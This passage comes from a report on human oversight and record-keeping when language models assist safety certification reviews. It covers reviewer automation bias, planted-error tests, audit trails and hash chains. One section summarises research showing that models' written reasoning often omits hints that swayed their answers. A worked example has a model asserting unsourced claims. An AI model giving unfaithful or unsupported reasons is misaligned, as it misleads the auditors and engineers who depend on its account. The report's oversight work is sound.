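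The drawback of having the person judge first is that they must do the whole job without the model's help. Showing them the model's conclusion first makes more sense when the hard part is finding the evidence, such as two values somewhere in 10,000 pages. Even then, the model can supply the relevant pages without its conclusion.

If engineers record their own verdicts before seeing the model's output, the company can also measure the model's influence. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises clinics to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to study the changes. Suppose that over 100 settled cases, engineers change eight wrong verdicts to right ones after seeing the model's output, and three right verdicts to wrong ones. The model has helped overall, but it has also misled engineers in three cases, which the company can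 find and learn from only if it has the initial verdicts.

### Evidence or a verdict

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, with an interval from 5.3 to 19.2. The diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

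Part of the gain came from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65 percent when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the model's mistaken first choice as their own diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, against 25 to 31 percent with the other two formats. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. People may pay too much attention to whatever comes first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners spent longer on the print at the top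 of a computer's list of possible matches, even though researchers had shuffled the list.

A model can argue persuasively for a false conclusion, so its reasoning is not a substitute for evidence. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. For certification work, it is safer to show the reviewer passages they can open, such as the row of the manual that gives the burn rate for climb, before showing the verdict.

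Another option is to show how doubtful the answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal can help only when the other models detect the error, so mistakes that all of them share would still get a green light.

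Warnings about an AI's uncertainty can lead to errors. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists who were shown the AI's uncertainty more often rejected correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised them to accept.

### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compared inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images, using an expert to determine the correct answers. Of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected, the inspectors cleared 840 that the model rejected, and the model cleared 339 that the inspectors rejected. Rejecting every image that either of them rejected would have caught all 8,627, but it would have increased wrongful rejections from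 1,224 for the inspectors alone to 5,697. The expert recorded no item that both had missed, and a company shouldn't expect the same result in its own work.

A human second reviewer who sees the first verdict responds differently depending on whether it came from an AI or a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI, so readers were, if anything, more willing to contradict the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent against 85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms at its chosen setting.

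For most reviews, it is reasonable to start with one attentive person who reaches a verdict before seeing the model's. Where an error could be catastrophic, a second person is worth the money if they work from the evidence without seeing either the first person's verdict or the model's. When two people both approve the same model's draft, the second approval may add little assurance.

### Planting errors to measure attention

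Airport security software has long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A company can test its reviewers similarly by taking cases with settled answers, making the model's proposal wrong in some of them, and mixing all the cases into the ordinary work. The catch rate is the share of these wrong proposals that a reviewer notices.

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 80 percent, but 30 is a small sample, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 61 to 92 percent. To see how much this matters, suppose that the model makes 1,000 proposals and 5 percent of them are wrong. The share of errors that get through is

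errors that get through = model's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| True catch rate | Errors caught (of 50) | Errors that get through | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | About 30 | About 20 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 92% | 46 | 4 | 0.4% |

The same test result is therefore compatible with four or 20 surviving errors. If a team of similar reviewers caught 240 of 300 errors, the interval would narrow to about 75 to 84 percent. Thirty errors per person are also too few to rank reviewers, because a colleague who catches 27 has an interval of about 73 to 98 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first reviewer's.

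The formula also shows why a better model doesn't always give a safer result. Suppose the company replaces its model with one that is wrong on only 2 percent of proposals, or 20 in 1,000. If reviewers become less careful because they rarely find errors, and their catch rate falls to 50 percent, ten errors still get through. The company therefore has to measure its reviewers' catch rate again whenever it changes the model.

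Several details decide whether the catch rate means anything:

- The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, so it is best to copy them from its failures on the reference set. A pressure with an extra zero is too easy.
- They should be rare. If a tenth of the queue is wrong, people will search harder than they do on an ordinary day, and the catch rate will come out too high.
- Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not where. Secret tests damage trust once someone discovers them.
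- Somebody other than the reviewer must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the work is released. If that can't be guaranteed, the company should plant them in copies of old files.

Draft Annex 22, the proposed European rule on AI in medicine factories, would require some measurement of this kind. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because the model gives input to a person's decision, PIC/S would require the manufacturer to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. The manufacturer would also have to keep records and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. For critical work or a lightly tested model, a person might have to review or test every output. The consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online says manufacturers would be testing the model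 less in return for monitoring the person more, and adds that most teams have far more practice at testing software than at monitoring people.

The draft doesn't include a way to monitor operators. The share of errors an operator catches would be a better measure than consistency alone, because someone who approves everything is consistent but catches no errors.

### Warning signs in the logs

Planting errors to test reviewers takes effort, so companies will also look at what their software already records. Reviewers who almost never overrule the model deserve attention, as do approvals that come too quickly for anyone to have read the evidence.

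In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Detailed comments fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

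The researchers think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. All four main agents received updates during the year, and if their code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less.

A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. If a model is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding nothing to overrule in 50 cases. If the model is wrong in 10 percent, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent, and 50 straight approvals should be investigated. The override rate therefore means little until the company compares it with the model's measured error rate on similar cases.

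Review times are harder still to interpret. An engineer who is logged as approving a 40-page analysis in 90 seconds may not have read it, or she may have read it on paper the day before, or reviewed the previous revision and needed to check only one changed paragraph. Long times aren't reliable evidence of careful review either. In Yu, Jia and colleagues' data, the median time from the submission of a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell. The changes probably spent longer waiting in a queue.

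Either pattern is a good reason to look further. A supervisor can ask the engineer to explain two or three recent approvals with the evidence open and the model's text hidden. Someone who did the work can usually do this. The researchers suggest having a second person inspect some of the work after a long run of approvals. Punishing people for short review times would be a mistake, because they would soon learn to leave the page open without reading it.

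### Is the reviewer a scapegoat?

Critics of human oversight argue that it can be a way to shift blame onto the person overseeing the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the damage in a crash. Blaming someone for missing an error is fair only if they had a realistic chance of catching it, and a reviewer who faces hundreds of mostly correct outputs a day may not have that chance. When something goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on the record, even though the company chose the model, set the pace and kept the savings.

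The law still holds the company responsible. The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner and reminded her that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs even if she hired contractors to make them. This only partly answers the objection, because an employee can lose a job or a licence even if the company is fined.

A chief engineer may sign for work without being able to check it fully, but knows who did the calculations, can question those people, and can rely on their signatures. With a model, there is no licence to revoke if the work is wrong, and its explanation of an earlier answer may be no more than a plausible reconstruction.

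A third reply is more persuasive. If nobody signs, nobody has the standing to stop a bad batch, and the auditor has no one to ask. The objection is then a case for giving the reviewer real control. That means enough time, access to the evidence, the right to refuse without having to justify the delay, and a signature that covers only what the person did. "I checked the burn rates against the current manual and judged 600 kg to be too low" is a statement that an engineer can fairly answer for. "I approve the attached analysis" may not be. (The next section covers how to store such a statement.)

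In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that the authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic and who remains responsible. EASA also accepts that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The review then replaces qualification, so a company that relies on it ought to have evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

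The objection holds for companies without such evidence. A company that gives one engineer 40 hours to review 1,000 requirements has allowed 2.4 minutes for each and has in effect decided how many errors will get through. If the measured catch rate at that pace is too low, the company can allow more time, qualify the tool or stop using it for that task. If it does none of these and an error reaches the aircraft, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the pace, and the record should name that person as well as the reviewer.

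## Recording the evidence behind one decision

A signature identifies who is responsible for a decision, but an auditor also needs the evidence the signer relied on. Several laws already specify part of what a record must contain, though most of them predate language models.

### What existing rules require

For nuclear plants, paragraph (d) of the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* requires a written evaluation that gives the reasons for concluding that a change needs no licence amendment. At least every 24 months, the operator must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. The rule doesn't set a format for the reasons or mention software that helped produce them.

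For medicines, the FDA's rules on electronic records are in the eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). Its *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning of the signature matters more when a model writes drafts, because an engineer who corrects a draft and signs as "author" claims more than one who signs as "reviewer". If the engineer signs as "reviewer", the record should identify the model that wrote the text. Open Security Architecture's *FDA 21 CFR Part 11* lists 30 requirements, including an audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted an entry. A change must not hide the earlier entry.

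Medicines inspectors also use data-integrity principles known by their initials, ALCOA. The principles predate language models, but each clearly applies to them.

| Principle | Meaning | How an AI-assisted record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell who or what made each entry | The record says "AI-assisted" without naming the model or version |
| Legible | People can read it for as long as they need it | The only record is a machine log that no one can follow |
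| Contemporaneous | Someone made the entry when the work happened | The company asks the model for its reasons a year later |
| Original | It is the first record or a true copy | The company keeps a tidied version of the output |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | The model's draft mentions a check that nobody did |

A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. If an engineer runs a model three times and keeps only the run that approved the batch, the record is incomplete even if every entry in it is accurate.

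### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as "high-risk". *Article 12*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification, where they include the identity of the people who verified each result. *Article 19*, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use the systems to keep logs for at least as long and assign competent people to oversee the systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of this oversight. To prove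 it, they need a named reviewer with the authority to decide and a record of what that person did when the system behaved abnormally.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, these duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

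The Act probably won't apply to most of the review tools discussed here. A system is high-risk if it is an Annex I product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Systems with an Annex III use are also high-risk, with some exceptions. A model that reads requirements in a design office isn't a component of the aircraft. Mondaq also explains that in some sectors, including civil aviation, the Act leaves most AI requirements to the sector's own laws. Annex I covers medical devices but not medicines.

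It is less clear whether Annex III covers AI in nuclear plants. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the annex covers safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply and some other infrastructure. A model that assesses a proposal to replace a valve is probably not covered, but one that monitors the running plant for dangerous conditions might be.

A company shouldn't rely on calling its tool "quality control". Mondaq's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, excludes quality control from the safety functions, but the amended Act excludes only systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control and similar work. Deciding whether a batch of medicine is safe to release is quality control, but its purpose is safety. The better argument is that the tool isn't part of any covered product.

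If a review tool did fall under Annex III, the draft guidelines would exempt it if it did only a "preparatory task", such as referring a person to relevant data, but not if it gave a specific recommendation. A model that only finds passages could therefore be exempt, while one that answers "acceptable" would not be.

### The fields of a decision record

None of these laws lists everything to store when a model contributes to a judgement. The following fields cover the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

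| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Criterion and its version | What did the reviewer have to decide, and under which edition of the procedure? |
| Rule-check results | What did ordinary software settle, and from which inputs? |
| Evidence, with file hashes | Which documents were available, and in which revision? |
| Model, version and settings | Which tool produced the output? |
| Full prompt and output | What did the model receive and return, word for word? |
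| Retrieved passages | Which pages did the search supply? |
| The person's finding, changes and reasons | What did the person conclude before and after seeing the output, and why? |
| Disagreements | Who or what reached a different conclusion, and how did someone resolve it? |
| Signature and time | Who answers for the decision, in what capacity, and since when? |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in a 200-page manual gives a completely different code. If an auditor computes a manual's hash and it matches the one in the record, the auditor knows that the manual is the same file the reviewer had. Nobody can rebuild the file from the hash, so the company has to keep the file too.

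The version of the criterion is easy to leave out of the record because everyone knows it at the time. If the company later tightens its procedure, a decision that was correct under issue 5 may look like a mistake under issue 6. For any workflow in which a model chooses the next step, Alnasir includes the decision rule or threshold in the minimum record, along with the model version, the input and the path taken. If the log shows only that task B followed task A, a reviewer can't tell why the software didn't choose task C.

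Rule results, the model's output and the person's conclusion belong in separate fields because an auditor tests each in a different way. The auditor can rerun a rule check and should get the same answer. The auditor can compare the model's output with its sources and, if the company froze everything needed to rerun the model, with the output of a new run. To test the person's conclusion, the auditor must weigh the evidence again. None of these tests is possible if the entry says only "Reviewed with AI assistance and found acceptable", because it doesn't show who or what found the requirement acceptable.

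A single status field can also hide a failure. If a script rejects a requirement because it contains a banned word and a model then accepts it, the acceptance may overwrite the rejection. If an engineer edits a model's draft and the software keeps only the edited text, the company can no longer measure how often its engineers correct the model or wrongly defer to it.

In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) used software and models to screen 56,198 web pages for statements that might need medical, legal or editorial review. Each resulting record held the suspect passage, its context and possible counterarguments, and Möller treats none of them as a finding until a person has ruled on it. When two models assessed 182 of the same cases, they agreed on 75.8 percent (kappa 0.53). If the records had said only "AI finding: problem",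 many of those findings would have depended on which model ran.

### A complete record for the low-fuel alert

An earlier section split the review of the requirement "The system shall alert the crew promptly when fuel quantity is low" into three rule checks and two judgements. The record below covers that review for an invented project, with the hashes shortened. The project asks the judgement questions even when a rule check fails, so that the requirement's author gets every comment at once. Its software hides the model's output until the reviewer has entered a first finding.

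| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | DR-0412: review of requirement FUEL-12, revision A, by J. Meyer |
| Criterion | Requirements Review Procedure, issue 5, questions 4 and 5. Does the requirement agree with the system requirement it links to? Would the alert be adequate for the crew? Possible answers: yes, no, not enough evidence. |
| Rule checks | Script version 2.3, 12 October 2026, 09:00 UTC. Identifier format: pass. Trace link to SYS-FUEL-4, revision C: pass. Banned words: **fail** ("promptly"). |
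| Evidence | SYS-FUEL-4, revision C (7c1e…). Performance manual, revision 7 (a90b…). Fuel design note 31, revision B (44d2…). |
| Model and settings | Review model 4.1 on the company's server, temperature 0, search index of 9 October, configuration file 18 (e3f7…) |
| Prompt | "Does FUEL-12 agree with SYS-FUEL-4, and would the alert be adequate for the crew in every phase of flight? Quote the source of each fact, with document and page. Answer yes, no or not enough evidence." The text of FUEL-12 and the retrieved passages followed. |
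| Retrieved passages | SYS-FUEL-4, page 1: "The crew shall receive the alert while at least 30 minutes of fuel remain." Design note 31, page 2: "Proposed threshold: 600 kg." Performance manual, page 41: "Cruise: 1,100 kg/h." |
| Model's output | "Yes. SYS-FUEL-4, page 1, requires the alert 'while at least 30 minutes of fuel remain'. Design note 31, page 2, gives 'Proposed threshold: 600 kg'. The performance manual, page 41, gives 'Cruise: 1,100 kg/h', so 600 kg lasts about 33 minutes. No other phase of flight burns fuel faster. 'Promptly' is clear in this context." |
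| Automatic check of the output | Three quotations found on the cited pages. Arithmetic correct. Two statements have no source: "No other phase of flight burns fuel faster" and "'Promptly' is clear in this context". |
| Reviewer's first finding | 09:40, output hidden. No to both questions. "The aircraft burns 1,500 kg/h in climb (performance manual, page 38), so 600 kg lasts 24 minutes, and SYS-FUEL-4 requires 30. FUEL-12 itself gives no threshold or time limit, so no test could show that the software fails it." |
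| Reviewer's final finding | 09:52, output visible. No to both questions, unchanged. "The model used the cruise rate. Its passages did not include page 38." |
| Disagreement | Model yes, reviewer no. The reviewer's answer stands because page 38 contradicts the model. Search fault reported to the tool's owner as T-88. |
| Action | J. Meyer to rewrite FUEL-12 with a threshold and a time limit, and to justify the threshold for climb. The new text gets its own record, linked to this one. |
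| Signature | R. Okafor, systems engineer, as reviewer, 12 October 2026, 09:58 UTC. "I checked the burn rates against revision 7 of the manual and reject FUEL-12." |

An auditor who opens this record in 2036 can reproduce the rejection even if nobody can run the model any more and Okafor has retired. The auditor can turn to page 38, divide 600 by 1,500 and get 24 minutes.

The list of retrieved passages also shows that the error started in the search, which never supplied page 38, where the climb rate appears. The company therefore needs to fix the search. With only the output to go on, it might have assumed that the model ignored the climb rate and spent a week rewriting the prompt. The model also made a separate mistake. It had seen only one burn rate, so it should have answered "not enough evidence" instead of claiming that no other phase burned fuel faster.

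The record would be just as useful if Okafor had wrongly agreed with the model. An auditor would see that the approval depended on a statement the software had marked as unsourced, and could ask why Okafor accepted it.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

A model generates the reasons for its answer the same way it generates any other text. They may leave out what actually decided the answer, even though they read like an account of how the model reached it.

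Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint had influenced it, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

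Certification files are full of remarks that hint at a verdict. A supplier's cover letter may call a threshold acceptable, or an earlier reviewer may have written "no concerns" in the margin. A model could base its verdict on either remark but give only technical reasons, so an auditor reading those reasons alone would not know that the remark had influenced it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a related problem without planting any hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was bigger, later or longer than another, then separately asked the reverse. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments had to be wrong, and the pattern suggests the model leaned towards "yes" and then found reasons for it. The pattern appeared in 13 percent of question pairs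 with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out the hint in the first experiment but almost never contradicted itself in the second, so consistent explanations can still be incomplete. Both experiments used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. A company can test a newer model by adding an irrelevant remark, such as a supplier's opinion, to some of its reference cases and, if the verdict changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention the remark.

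The reasoning is still worth storing. In the fuel example, the reviewer could see from it at once which burn rate the model had used. But reviewers should treat it as a list of claims to check rather than as evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

Quotations and calculations deserve more weight because an auditor can check them without knowing how the model produced them, for example by looking up whether the figure on page 41 is 1,100. Software can do much of this checking at scale. In Möller's project, it found the quoted passage on the captured web page for 31,347 of 35,998 records, or 87 percent. Nearly all the other records had a quotation that the software couldn't find. A failed search doesn't prove the model invented the quotation, since a stray line break can also prevent an exact match, but a person can then check those records.

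As with the citation checks described earlier, a match doesn't show that the conclusion is right. All three quotations in the fuel record were accurate, but the verdict was wrong because of a page the model didn't quote.

### Four published designs

Researchers published several designs for such records in 2026, but none was for certification reviews. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running history of a model and the decisions people make about it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes software that links a conclusion back to its sources. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) sets out a format for proving what happened after an AI system's decision. *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear) describes a system built at Idaho National Laboratory that drafts nuclear safety reports from retrieved passages.

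| Design | What one entry describes | Tests so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | An event in a model's life, such as an update or an approval | A small working program that logs such events | Use by real auditors |
| Nakrani | One step towards a conclusion | The software detected all 2,000 deliberate alterations to stored records, and recording took about 22 microseconds per step | Whether reviewers find evidence faster |
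| Abak | One stage of carrying out a decision | All 54 of the developer's release checks succeeded, and an outside programmer's verifier gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases | Speed, ease of use and large workloads |
| Mandelli and colleagues | One passage, with its document, page, time and hash | A draft of 53 sections of one reactor's safety report | Drafting time and errors compared with human authors |

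Ojewale and colleagues record approvals, waivers and formal statements by people as separate events, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. An auditor could then see who allowed review model 4.1 onto the project, and on what conditions. The design is less suited to recording a single verdict. Its common fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but the criterion and the engineer's reasons would have to go into a general "details" field. Both of the researchers' examples, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are hypothetical.

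Nakrani's design is closer to the fuel record. It has six types of step: source, retrieval, transformation (of data), inference (a model's output), decision and attestation (a person's sign-off). Each step links to the steps it depends on. For the fuel alert, the model's "yes" would link to the search and through it to page 41, while Okafor's "no" would link directly to page 38. An auditor could follow the links from each verdict and see that the two were based on different pages. To protect confidential documents, the software can store a file's hash instead of the file, but the hash is useful only as long as somebody else keeps the original.

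Both designs, like any log, depend on honest entries, as Abak says in the heading "Evidence is not truth". Nakrani's tests show that the software detects changes to a stored record, but it can't determine whether the record was originally true.

Abak uses separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, the action somebody takes and the effect somebody observes, and a record of one doesn't prove the next. In the fuel example, the record of Okafor's rejection doesn't show that anyone told the software team, that the team removed the requirement, or that the next build left it out. A company could have a perfect record of the rejection and still fly software that implements the rejected requirement. Each AIREP record must also state what it doesn't cover, and software that compares the records reports missing evidence as missing, not as a pass.

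AIREP records the policy behind a decision but doesn't require the exact version. This matters for certification because an auditor may be unable to apply the rules as they stood at the time. A company that adopts AIREP would have to add the criterion's version to its records. The test results should be read with some care because the release checks were the developer's own and the outside programmer had the expected answers in advance. Abak attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in those answers.

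### Making the evidence the authority

Mandelli and colleagues give the model the least authority. In their design, the facts must come from the reactor owner's documents, and the model only puts them into words. They write that the model's reasoning "is not auditable", but this is a design principle they did not test. An auditor who doubts a sentence checks it against the passage it cites, without relying on the model.

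The system divides every document into passages and attaches the source details to each. For each section of the report, it searches for relevant passages and compares them with a list of topics that the NRC's guidance requires. The model then receives only the chosen passages. It must cite one for each factual claim and insert a marker wherever the passages don't cover a required topic. Finally, software compares each sentence with the passages and flags any sentence that resembles none of them.

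The pilot used about 140 documents on a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The first draft took about 90 minutes. The researchers count 47 sections as written by the model, and 28 of these contained a total of 201 markers for missing information. They treat the markers as a success because an author working by hand might have written around the gaps without flagging them. They may be right, but they didn't compare the system with human authors.

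One section wrongly described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, when this reactor uses low-enriched uranium. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. In both cases, the search had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor. The model drew on a real document but was still wrong about this reactor, much as the fuel-alert model was wrong despite having a real page on cruise. The final comparison with the sources is unlikely to catch such errors, because "highly enriched" and "low-enriched" occur in very similar sentences.

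The researchers corrected these faults by giving the search more specific instructions. After redrafting nine sections, they reported no remaining unsupported claims. They counted a claim as unsupported only if it had no source, so some claims may still cite the wrong source. The system also compared numbers across sections and found three conflicts, including two values for the reactor's rated power. One of those values came from a source that gave a design limit from before a licence amendment. Comparing numbers this way is simple, needs no model, and would be worth doing for any large file.

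None of the four projects tested whether someone uninvolved in the decision can use the record to reach the same conclusion or find the mistake, which is what an auditor most needs to know. A company can test this by giving an engineer from another team the records of 20 past decisions with the verdicts hidden, then counting how often the engineer reaches the same verdict or can show what was wrong with it. If the engineer has to ask the original reviewer for help, the record is missing something.

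### Recording too little or too much

Like the tick-box checklists described earlier, a record of a model's judgement can contain too little evidence. This usually happens when a team stores the verdict but discards the prompt and passages. Discarding them saves almost no storage, because the whole log of an 80-call review is only about 16 megabytes of text.

A 16-megabyte log is too long for anyone to read. It contains about four million tokens, or three million words, which would take 200 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If that log is the only record, the auditor will still depend on somebody's summary of it, even though the company has kept everything.

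Records also create work for the people who have to act on them. Möller's system, meant to help specialists decide what to read first, sent 21,452 records for case review. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 3,575 hours, about two years of one person's working time. The 201 markers in the Idaho draft were easier to use because each identified a missing topic that the team could assign to someone.

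The best arrangement is a short record backed by a complete log. The short record looks like the fuel-alert table and takes a few minutes to read. Each entry points to the full item in the log, which the auditor opens only when something looks wrong. Software should copy the entries from the stored fields. If a model summarizes them instead, the auditor will be relying on a model's account of a model's work, which may leave out the disagreement or the unsourced claim.

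Software can fill in everything except the person's finding and reasons, so only those take much human time. The review of 1,000 requirements in an earlier section took 167 hours of reading, and five minutes of writing per requirement would add 83 hours. If engineers instead spend five minutes on the 100 requirements that they reject or on which they disagree with the model, and one minute on each of the other 900, the writing adds about 23 hours. One minute is enough for a sentence. A standard phrase such as "Reviewed, no issues" is no better than a tick, so the sentence should contain something that the engineer could learn only from the evidence, such as "Climb rate on page 38 gives 34 minutes".

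According to *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"*, a nuclear operator who screens out a change has to document the decision only in proportion to its safety significance. But the screener may have misjudged that significance. In the earlier example of paint flakes that could clog the emergency cooling strainers, someone who thinks the repainting is trivial will write almost nothing, so the auditor will find the thinnest record where the mistake is. Even a minor decision therefore needs one sentence on why it is minor, such as "This wall is outside the reactor building, so paint cannot reach the strainers".

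When a model filters what people read, the log needs more detail on the items the model withholds than on those it passes on. No engineer writes a finding on withheld items, so the log is the only record of why they went unread.

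## Storing, auditing and reopening past decisions

An auditor who opens a 2026 decision record in 2036 needs some assurance that nobody has changed it. Several established techniques make edits to a file detectable, though no software can stop an administrator with full access from making them.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain uses the hashes described in the previous section to link the entries in a log. The software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together. Real chains use a method such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can show the principle. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Suppose a log holds three figures from the low-fuel review:

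| Entry | Figure | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert threshold | 600 kg | 7 × 0 + 600 = 600 | 600 |
| 2. Burn rate in climb | 1,500 kg/h | 7 × 600 + 1,500 = 5,700 | 700 |
| 3. Time the crew needs | 30 min | 7 × 700 + 30 = 4,930 | 930 |

Suppose someone changes the burn rate in entry 2 to 1,100 to make the threshold look safe. Recalculating the entry now gives 5,300, so its hash should be 300, but the log has 700. If the forger replaces 700 with 300, entry 3 fails instead, because 7 × 300 + 30 = 2,130 gives a hash of 130 and the log has 930. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate the hashes of entry 2 and every later entry.

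This toy hash is easy to defeat, since changing 1,500 to 2,500 leaves it at 700. Nobody knows a practical way to change data without changing its SHA-256 hash.

Inserting an entry, reordering entries or deleting one from the middle also breaks the chain. Nakrani took only 1.21 seconds to verify 100,000 entries. But if someone deletes the last few entries, the shorter chain is still consistent. Nakrani also acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can edit an entry and recalculate everything after it. In the toy log, this produces a consistent chain whose last hash is 130.

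### Outside copies, signatures and timestamps

The company can close both gaps by regularly giving its latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as a customer or a commercial timestamping service. If that party received 930 on 12 October, the company can't later present a chain that ends in 130. The outside party receives only the hash, so it learns nothing confidential. In Abak's design, an outside witness signs the latest hash together with the length of the chain and the time. Entries made since the last deposit aren't protected, so a company that deposits a hash once a day could still rewrite that day's records.

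A digital signature shows who approved an entry. Software combines the signer's private key with the record's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that record. To connect the key with R. Okafor, the auditor needs a trustworthy register of key owners. Abak gives no credit for a public key that arrives inside the record, because a forger could create a new key pair and enclose the public key.

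Signatures also need a reliable date, because a company can set its own clocks back. To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both. Suppose Okafor's private key leaks in 2030 and the company cancels it. A thief could use the key to sign a false record and date it 2026. The auditor can still trust Okafor's genuine signature if an outside timestamp shows that it existed before the leak.

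Over 40 years, the signature method itself may become unsafe. A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with Ed25519, the only method that the current version of Abak's format supports. An archive can guard against this by getting new timestamps for its old records from a service that uses a newer method, before the old method fails.

None of this makes a record true or complete. The chain, signature and timestamp will all be valid even if an engineer logs only the run that approved a batch. To prevent this, the software should write each entry automatically, before anyone sees the output. The auditor can also compare the log with figures the company doesn't control. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage by model and access key. If the export shows much more use than the log accounts for, somebody has run the model without recording it.

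### Checking which model ran

The low-fuel record lists "Review model 4.1", but the provider could have used a cheaper model, or a fault could have changed how the model ran. Text alone rarely shows which model wrote it, so researchers have developed statistical tests for this.

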